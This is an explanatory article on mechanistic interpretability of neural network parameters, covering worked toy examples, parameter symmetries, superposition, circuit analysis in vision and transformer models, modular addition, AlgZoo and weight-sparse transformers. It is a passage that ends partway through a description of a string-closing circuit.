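# Interpretability of neural network parameters as an open research problem

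## What a parameter is, and what it would mean to interpret one

Interpretability of neural network parameters is the attempt to explain, in terms people can understand, what the numbers inside a trained neural network do. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of such numbers, called its parameters. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets their values. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs on a large body of examples are close to the desired ones. After training, the network uses the same parameters for every input. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody can yet explain most of them.

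Interpreting parameters is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its output, not only which output it gives. Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the parameters to the binary file of a compiled program. In this comparison, the activations, the numbers a network computes while processing one input, correspond to the contents of memory while the program runs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) judge in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that earlier work uncovered substantial structure in the activations but explained little of how the parameters compute with them.

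Readable parameters would be useful mainly because they apply to every input, including inputs that nobody has tried. An engineer who understood them could predict how a network will behave on a new kind of text, where test results from the old kind are a weak guide. An auditor could check whether a capability is absent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. Engineers could also change a single behaviour by editing a few parameters, though Barez and colleagues caution that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour has not so far guaranteed reliable control over it.

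### A network with nine parameters

Suppose two thermometers hang in one room. A network should output zero while their readings agree to within one degree, and otherwise the number of degrees by which they exceed that tolerance. With x₁ and x₂ for the readings, the following does the job:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. The units that compute h₁ and h₂ are neurons, and the values of h₁ and h₂ on a given input are their activations. The six weights are the numbers that multiply an input or an activation: 1 and −1 going into the first neuron, −1 and 1 going into the second, and 1 and 1 going from the neurons to the output. The three biases are the constants that the network adds: −1 for each neuron and 0 for the output. For readings of 20 and 17, the first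 neuron gives ReLU(20 − 17 − 1) = 2, the second gives ReLU(−20 + 17 − 1) = 0, and the output is 2.

Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer. The layer's weights can be written as a matrix W, with one row per neuron and one column per input, so the whole layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b). Here W has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and b is (−1, −1). Larger networks stack many layers, with each layer taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs. Without a ReLU or some other nonlinear function between layers, the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and the stack could do no more than one layer.

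### Coefficients and weights

Linear regression is the usual example of a model with readable parameters. If a formula predicts the price of a house as β₀ + β₁·(floor area) + β₂·(age), then β₁ is how much the prediction rises for each additional square metre when age stays the same. This is true of every house, and understanding it doesn't require knowing β₂.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. He did not think linear models automatically meet this standard, because their inputs must themselves be interpretable and their coefficients can be fragile. For instance, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.

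A weight deep inside a network is harder to interpret than any regression coefficient. It multiplies an activation that has no name, and the result passes through a nonlinear function before reaching the output, so the size and even the existence of the weight's effect vary from input to input. Olah compares parameters to code in a program. The line y = x + 5 means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, and a parameter that links two activations likewise has no meaning until someone understands both.

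Even then, "what does this parameter do?" combines at least three questions. We can separate them using the thermometer example, by looking at the weight of −1 that multiplies x₂ in the first neuron.

- *On which inputs does it matter?* Set it to zero, and the first neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − 1). In a room where both readings are above one degree, this changes the output every time.
- *What does it compute there?* It subtracts the second reading from the first.
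- *What role does that play in the whole?* The subtraction makes the first neuron measure how far x₁ exceeds x₂. The second neuron measures the opposite excess, and their sum no longer depends on which thermometer is the warmer.

With readings of 17 and 20, the first neuron outputs zero because of its incoming weight of −1. Without that weight, the neuron would output 16, and the network would output 18 instead of the correct answer, 2. The weight from the first neuron to the output does not affect the network's output for this input, because it multiplies zero. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that, for any given input, some of a large network's parameters also have no effect, either because a ReLU outputs zero or because the activations have no component in the direction to which the weights respond.

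Papers differ in which of the questions they address. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask only when a weight matters, and they acknowledge that this falls short of a full understanding. For example, someone could know that a weight matters inside quotation marks without knowing whether it makes a closing mark more or less likely.

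Explanations also differ in how many inputs they cover. A local explanation covers one input. For example, with readings of 20 and 17, the weight contributed −17 to the first neuron's sum. A global explanation covers all inputs. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) classifies Lipton's decomposability as global, module-by-module understanding of a model. Much work on language models falls between the two. It describes a circuit, a small set of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation, and tests the description on inputs from one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim object that a single weight may take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each, so an account of the weight that is correct on one task can be badly incomplete overall.

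### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. An embedding matrix assigns a vector to each token. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the total into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

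One of a layer's two blocks is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a larger version of the thermometer network. It computes W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ at each position separately, where h is the residual stream and σ is ReLU or a similar function. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

The other block consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head's parameters are four weight matrices. At every position, the query matrix W_Q produces a short query vector and the key matrix W_K produces a short key vector. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another determines how strongly the head draws on the second position. The value matrix W_V produces a value vector, which contains the information the head can move. The head averages the values in the proportions set by the queries and keys, and the output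 matrix W_O maps the average back into the residual stream. These proportions, which programmers often call "attention weights", are activations rather than parameters, because the model computes them afresh for every text.

### Why the raw values resist reading

One obstacle is that different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, 3·ReLU(2x), 6·ReLU(x) and ReLU(6x) are the same function, because ReLU(αx) equals α·ReLU(x) for any positive α. We therefore need both weights to know how strongly the neuron affects the output. In general, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. The thermometer network would work equally well if its first neuron had incoming weights of 2 and −2, a bias of −2 and an outgoing weight of ½. Its tolerance of one degree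 depends only on the ratio of the bias to the weights.

You can also reorder the neurons in a layer, moving their weights with them, without changing what the network computes. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives a formal definition that covers both reordering and rescaling. A parameter symmetry is a map φ from parameter settings to parameter settings such that, for every θ, the networks with parameters θ and φ(θ) have the same output on every input. Reordering is a symmetry for any activation function. Rescaling requires an activation function whose output is multiplied by the same factor when its input is multiplied by a positive number. ReLU has this property, but sigmoid and tanh do not, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. ReLU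 networks can also have hidden symmetries that neither operation accounts for, according to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

Reordering and rescaling are fairly mild obstacles. Reordering only relabels the neurons, and a convention can remove the freedom to rescale, for example by giving every neuron's incoming weight vector the same length. The residual stream poses a harder problem. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate it, together with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. Such a rotation can alter every entry of those matrices, and no set of coordinates for the stream is more natural than another. Attention heads have a similar problem. A head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through their product, so applying any invertible matrix after W_V and undoing it before W_O leaves the output unchanged. A single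 entry of W_V therefore has hardly any meaning on its own, although the product may have a clear one. Whether such non-uniqueness counts against interpretation in general is a separate dispute.

The rotation problem doesn't apply to MLP neurons, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so distinguishes the neurons' directions from all others. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle element common to all of them. The paper adds that if a neuron with five meanings connects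 to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which can't be considered individually. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports polysemanticity in attention heads as well.

By contrast, Olah and colleagues found neurons in the same classifier that detect curves. The weights connecting earlier curve detectors to these neurons trace out a curve, and the researchers could work out from those weights how the neurons detect curves. They argue that individual weights become meaningful once the features at both ends are known, but getting clean features at both ends is difficult.

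The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in a tiny network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

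Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias can filter out this interference when only one feature is present, which is usually the case for rare features. The arrangement makes parameters harder to interpret, because each of the two dimensions, and every weight attached to it, serves several features at once. Some of the resulting connections between features have no use, and researchers call them interference weights.

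Superposition and polysemanticity are nonetheless different. If two features lie diagonally across two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic, even though two dimensions are enough to represent two features without superposition. The residual stream can also hold features in superposition, although it has no neurons. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) describes its networks as toys and states that it is very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

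### Measuring what a parameter does

Because parameter values are so hard to read directly, most studies also intervene on the network. In ablation, researchers remove all or part of a component and record how the output changes. Ablating a weight normally means setting it to zero.

Setting activations to zero is contentious. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component, and lists alternatives: the component's average activation, its activation on some other input, or the constant that least damages the model's predictions. The choice seems to matter less for weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared setting weights to zero with setting them to the mean of their matrix, and found that the typical disturbance to the model's predictions differed by only about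 2 per cent, because the mean is so close to zero.

Two quantities express the size of an ablation's effect. One is the change in cross-entropy loss, which is the loss after the ablation minus the loss before. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts actual text. At each position it is −ln p, in units called nats, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss on a text is the average over positions. A model that assigns the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats at that position, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0.

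Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's predictions before and after the ablation, regardless of which answer is right. If p is the original probability of each possible token and q is its probability after the ablation, the KL divergence is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero only if the probabilities are unchanged.

KL divergence and the change in cross-entropy loss can give different pictures of an ablation's effect. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and an ablation shifts these to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.51 nats. But if the first token is the right one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11, and by that measure the ablation has improved the model. Over a long text, such gains and losses can cancel, so that a weight with real effects appears to have none. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore use KL divergence to find the places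 where a weight acts, and the change in cross-entropy to measure how much it matters overall.

Neither number is easy to compare across models of different sizes. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of brief posts, Bushnaq argues that the same KL divergence probably reflects far more internal destruction in GPT-4 than in its much smaller predecessor GPT-2. He reasons that if 95 per cent of GPT-4's circuits were destroyed, the remaining 5 per cent might still get most of the common next tokens roughly right.

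## Reading weight matrices directly in small networks

Researchers first read trained weights in image networks, where they could tell what many of the neurons respond to. In 2020 and 2021 the online journal *Distill* published the Circuits thread, a series of articles mostly about InceptionV1. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote that pictures of a vision model's first-layer weights were common because those weights connect directly to the colours of the image. As far as they knew, nobody before the series had traced a meaningful algorithm in the weights between hidden layers.

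### Curve detectors

The main test case was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. According to *Curve Detectors*, another article in the series, curves are a modest step beyond the edge detectors that most researchers already accepted, and artificial curves are easy to generate for experiments.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every place in the image, so the connection between two of its neurons can be a grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues examined the five-by-five grid from an early, cruder curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights lie along an arc, with zero or small negative weights around it. The later neuron's activation rises if the early detector has responded, at any point on the arc, to a short piece of curve running in the right direction.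 Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc, so they lower the activation. Detectors for curves at other angles have much the same grid, rotated, so someone who understands one detector understands most of the others.

A convincing reading of the weights can still be wrong. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested theirs in *Curve Circuits* by building a second curve-detecting network, setting its weights by hand using the ideas they had found in the trained one. On synthetic curves, the handmade neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence for the reading because the trained circuit has about 50,000 parameters, although the handmade version handled colours and textures less well. The test can't show that the trained neurons do nothing else, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they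 did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the circuit.

Voss and colleagues usually inspected only a neuron's largest weights because there were too many small ones, and they did not know how much the small ones affected the neuron's behavior. They also often multiplied weight matrices together to see how a neuron depends on others two or more layers back. This ignores the nonlinear function between layers and can hide a real effect. In the thermometer network, the path from x₁ to the output has a weight of 1 through the first neuron and −1 through the second, so multiplying the matrices gives a weight of zero even though the output depends on x₁. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, which respond to fine detail on either side of a smooth area.

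Individual neurons may also be the wrong units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) revisits the same network with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It identifies curve detectors that are not apparent in any single neuron.

### Attention heads as tables of tokens

The residual stream of a language model has no neurons to name, and its coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues avoided both difficulties by multiplying matrices together until each end of the product was a token. They studied attention-only transformers, which have no MLPs, with one or two layers. For each head of a one-layer model, they obtained two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

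query-key circuit = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

output-value circuit = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Here W_E is the embedding matrix, W_U is the unembedding matrix and ᵀ denotes the transpose. Each entry in the query-key circuit is one token's pre-softmax attention score for another. Each entry in the output-value circuit is the amount by which attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token. Rotating the residual stream changes the individual matrices but neither product.

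Together the tables give rules such as "if *keep* came earlier and the present token is *in*, make *mind* more likely". They also explain some odd mistakes that Elhage and colleagues often saw. A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the output-value circuit links "keep" to "mind" and to "bay" regardless of the word in between.

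The most common rule was copying, in which an earlier token makes its own reappearance more likely. The researchers used eigenvalues to detect copying without reading every entry of the matrix. A matrix multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a number, called the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue of an output-value circuit means that some weighted group of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. The measure is fallible because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

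With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, because the algorithm is no longer a mystery but nobody could hold the whole model in their head.

In a two-layer model, the output of one head can affect where another attends. Elhage and colleagues found that small models use this mainly to build induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Take the text "Ada Byron wrote programs. Ada", and suppose that each word is one token. The model predicts "Byron" as follows:

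1. A first-layer head attends from every token to the one before it. At "Byron", it adds to the residual stream a record that the previous token was "Ada".
2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from these records. The query at the final "Ada" therefore matches the key at "Byron".
3. The induction head attends to "Byron", and its output-value circuit raises the logit of "Byron" as the next token.

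On this account, the output-value circuit should copy, and the query-key circuit, with the first-layer head's matrices multiplied in on the key side, should give high scores to pairs of identical tokens. Both products should therefore have mainly positive eigenvalues, and they did in all the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for their strong connection to the first-layer head, but they argue that this did not guarantee the result, because a strong connection need not be a positive one. The heads also attended to the right places in sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which does not help.

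Larger language models also contain induction heads. But MLPs hold two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding them.

### Modular addition

The most complete success in reading the weights of a transformer with an MLP involved modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number called the modulus and keeping the remainder. Clock arithmetic works this way, with five hours after ten o'clock being three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and found that they convert addition into rotation around a circle.

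A modulus of 7 is enough to show the algorithm, whose steps *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also sets out. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, and call this spacing ω. To add 5 and 4, the network starts from their coordinates on the circle, the cosines and sines of 5ω and 4ω, which its embedding matrix contains. The attention and MLP layers then combine them by the identities

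cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)·cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)·sin(ωb)

For a = 5 and b = 4 the results are −0.22 and 0.97. These are the coordinates of 9ω, which is one full turn plus 2ω, so the point is in the position of the number 2. Lastly, the output weights give each candidate answer c the score

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))·cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))·sin(ωc)

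For a fixed c, cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are constants, so the last step needs only weights. The score is highest when c is the right answer. With the large modulus of 113 that the researchers used, however, neighbouring answers would score nearly as well. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies, which means going round the circle in larger steps, and adds the scores. For 5 + 4 with modulus 7, adding a second frequency of 2ω has this effect:

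| Candidate answer | Score with ω | Score with ω and 2ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

The evidence in the weights comes from the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It can show which frequencies make up a single coordinate of the embedding as the input number runs from 0 to 112. A random matrix would contain all frequencies. The trained networks used between three and eight, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), and the same frequencies appeared in their activations and attention. Rotating the residual stream mixes the coordinates but cannot introduce a new frequency, so the rotation problem does not arise. Nanda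 and colleagues further checked the algorithm by ablating parts of the computation frequency by frequency.

Reading the weights also helped explain grokking, in which these networks first memorise the examples and then, much later and rather suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly. Nanda and colleagues saw the trigonometric mechanism grow gradually in the weights before performance on new examples jumped. The jump came while training was removing the memorised answers.

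The result has held up in simpler networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes networks of ReLU neurons in which each neuron's incoming weights, plotted against the input number, follow a wave of a single frequency, and its outgoing weights follow a wave of the same frequency. The pattern appeared in every training run.

Even so, one reading does not cover all networks that can do the task. In the earlier work that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* (2025) reviews, the number of frequencies that one-layer MLPs used was about half the modulus, far more than transformers used, and changes to the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that models without attention can use algorithms that do not rely on the trigonometric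 identities. One way to avoid the multiplication in those identities is to find the midpoint between two points on the circle, which lies in a direction halfway between their angles, and double that angle to get the sum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies this variety. If so, it is more abstract than the circuits researchers had described, and reading a particular network still requires examining its weights.

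It also helped that mathematicians had long understood the task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the method to other group operations, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Nobody has a comparable list of patterns to look for in a language model's weights.

### Bilinear layers and singular vectors

Multiplying two quantities, as the trigonometric algorithm requires, is awkward for an ordinary MLP, which has to approximate the product with several nonlinear neurons. A bilinear MLP multiplies directly. Each of its neurons has two incoming weight vectors, w and v, and its activation is the product (w·x)(v·x), with no ReLU or similar function applied to it. An output is a weighted sum of such products:

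y = Σⱼ uⱼ (wⱼ·x)(vⱼ·x)

Multiplying this out gives a sum over pairs of inputs, y = Σ Bₘₙ xₘ xₙ. The matrix B depends only on the weights, and its entries state how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. One can always write B symmetrically, and a symmetric matrix has eigenvectors at right angles to each other. If these are e₁, e₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

y = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ·x)²

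For instance, a neuron that computes x₁x₂ has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, and the decomposition is ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². For inputs of 3 and 2, this is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. In a larger layer, a few eigenvalues may be much larger in magnitude than the rest, and a few input patterns then account for most of what the output can respond to. Researchers can compute these patterns from the weights, without any data.

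Researchers have proposed bilinear layers as a drop-in replacement for ordinary ones, but a network has to be trained with them from the start, so the method cannot be applied to existing ReLU networks. Stacking bilinear layers also complicates the analysis, because two in a row compute products of four inputs and three compute products of eight. A large eigenvalue shows a pattern that an output could respond to, but real inputs may never contain that pattern.

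For an ordinary weight matrix, the closest counterpart is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the direction vᵢ the input contains, multiplies by the singular value σᵢ, and writes the result along uᵢ. The vᵢ are at right angles to one another, as are the uᵢ. In language models, researchers have passed singular vectors through the unembedding matrix and found that the highest-scoring tokens often form recognisable clusters of associated words. In image models, Brown reported exploratory work that treated the singular directions of convolutional layers as neurons. This work relied on data, unlike the eigendecomposition of a bilinear layer, because it projected the network's activations onto each direction and then studied the result with the usual tools.

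A cluster of related words suggests what a direction is about but falls far short of explaining what the matrix computes. There is also a mathematical reason to expect singular vectors to mix features. Suppose a matrix detects two features equally strongly, their directions f₁ and f₂ are 60 degrees apart, and the matrix writes them to separate outputs. The singular vectors on the input side are then proportional to f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, and neither is a feature. Features in superposition overlap in this way, and there may be more of them than the rank of the matrix, which is the most components the SVD can have. Some later methods therefore allow more components than the rank.

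### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo*, from the research non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a stricter test of how well people can interpret small networks. It is a collection of transformers and recurrent networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

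ARC regards an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which means working out how often the network will be right from its weights, without running it on examples. One test is whether the estimate is at least as close to the true accuracy as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC's criterion for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting, is more demanding. It adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts that the explanation takes from the weights are and how surprising the accuracy still is given the explanation. The total should be no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, which is roughly a measure of how far training had to narrow down the possible weights.

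ARC's worked examples use networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The networks read one number at a time and update their neurons using the same weights at each step. For a sequence of two numbers, ARC trained a network with two neurons and 10 parameters, which is wrong about once in 13,000 cases. Its output is piecewise linear, and the researchers could check every piece. They needed 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights and 4 for comparing coefficients in four of the pieces. In each of the other two, a pair of coefficients had to agree to within one part in 2¹¹, which took 11 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly what training needed to find such a network, so ARC considers this one understood.

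They could also improve it by hand. With suitable round numbers for weights, the two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second. This is the thermometer network's hidden layer with no tolerance, and with it the network always gives the right answer.

Checking every patch does not scale, because the number of patches grows exponentially with the length of the computation. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling, but the researchers are less sure that they fully understand this network.

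The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Here the researchers looked for features, much as the Distill authors had. Two neurons, numbered 2 and 4, turned out to keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, after rescaling, they follow approximately these rules:

new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4

new neuron 4 = ReLU(input − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

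Both neurons start at zero. Inputs of 3, 5 and 2 in turn give the pair values of (0, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 0). The sums are 3, 5 and 5, which are the largest inputs so far at each step. Three more neurons use this running maximum. One computes how far it exceeds the latest input, and the other two do the same with one particular earlier number left out of the maximum. The researchers extended the idea into a handmade network with 22 neurons that reaches 99 per cent accuracy.

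ARC counts this as a failure, although it might be a success by the standard of *Curve Circuits*. The researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones, and they could not derive the 95.3 per cent figure by adding up the errors in their approximations. ARC's standard arguably asks for more than understanding usually does, since a mechanic can explain an engine without deriving its failure rate. ARC itself suggests that "interpretability" may not be the right name for its approach. But the standard does show what a description leaves out, which here is a large part of a small network. The five neurons that ARC could read have few strong connections. Most of the other eleven are densely connected, and ARC has no account of them.

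## Training networks to have few weights

One response to densely connected neurons like those that ARC could not explain is to build networks in which every neuron has few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the main attempt to do this for language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers in which nearly all weights are exactly zero. Such networks are called weight-sparse, and ordinary networks are called dense.

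### The argument and its weak points

The case for weight sparsity has three steps:

1. In a dense network, superposition spreads each concept over many weights.
2. A neuron with only a few connections cannot spread a concept in this way.
3. Forcing most weights to zero should therefore produce circuits that people can read.

The claim about superposition is a hypothesis. Gao and colleagues' version is that a dense model approximates the computations of a much larger and tidier sparse one. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide. If so, these neurons are less tangled than the hypothesis implies. Their weights may still be hard to read, because in a dense model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, even a neuron with one clear meaning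 has 2,048 incoming weights and as many outgoing ones.

A concept can still be spread across several sparsely connected neurons, each holding a share of it. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts in their own models were spread over a handful of units that also did other work, especially on harder tasks, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network however few connections it has.

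Having few weights does not guarantee a simple computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned a trained vision transformer. The remaining weights fell more clearly into separate groups, but the circuits for recognising particular classes of image were slightly larger than in the dense model at the same fidelity. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30 per cent of GPT-2's MLP neurons and examined a well-studied circuit that picks out which of two people a sentence is about to name. All 26 of the circuit's attention heads survived, but the heads that should promote the right name now suppressed it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7 per cent of the time.

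These two results concern cuts made after training, so they are weaker evidence against the method of Gao and colleagues, in which the network is sparse while it learns and can adapt its computation to the sparsity. Weight sparsity also gives a guarantee that other approaches lack. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes it as a very straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights. Weight sparsity cannot guarantee that a complicated skill has a short description, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that cannot be described briefly.

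### Training and pruning

The models follow the general design of GPT-2, usually with 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels. They are trained on Python code written by larger language models. After each training step, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the entries 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −1.2 gives 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. The next step can change any weight, including those at zero, so a removed connection can return if its weight grows large enough to displace another.

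Training starts with a dense network and gradually lowers the proportion of nonzero weights, normally over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. An activation function also zeroes all but the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. One component, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it, stays dense so that the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies.

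Even a sparse model is too big to read all at once. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. In one task, the model must write either `.add` or `+=` after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that can do it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another is a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

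The search, which they call pruning, works as follows:

1. Attach an on/off switch to every node.
2. Freeze the activation of each node that is off at its average over the training text. This is mean ablation.
3. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to reduce the loss on the task and the number of active nodes together. An on/off switch has no slope to follow, so the algorithm substitutes a smooth curve when it calculates the gradient.
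4. Find the number of nodes at which the loss just reaches the target of 0.15 nats. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of 86 per cent would have this loss.

Pruning leaves the weights of the model alone, although it does rescale and shift the final logits.

### Smaller circuits, at a price

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. Gao and colleagues also tried the reverse ablation, removing only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are therefore necessary for the tasks, and also sufficient when the rest of the model is mean-ablated.

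With the total number of parameters fixed, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same shrinks the circuits and improves prediction, because each neuron has fewer connections and there are more possible positions for the nonzero weights. Longer training improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

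Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for whether people can understand a circuit, so they interpreted three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

### Closing a string

The simplest of the three decides how to end a string in code such as `print("hello`. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. In these examples, the opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, and so do the closing ones. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works like this:

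1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark. It has a positive activation on `("` and on `('`. A second neuron distinguishes them, with a positive activation on `("` and a negative one on `('`.
2. A head in a later attention layer uses the output of the detector as its key. Its query at the final token is a positive constant, so the head attends to whichever token the detector has marked.
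3. The head uses the output of the classifier as its value, and therefore copies a positive or negative number to the final position.
4. A positive number there makes the double closing mark more likely, and a negative number makes the single one more likely.

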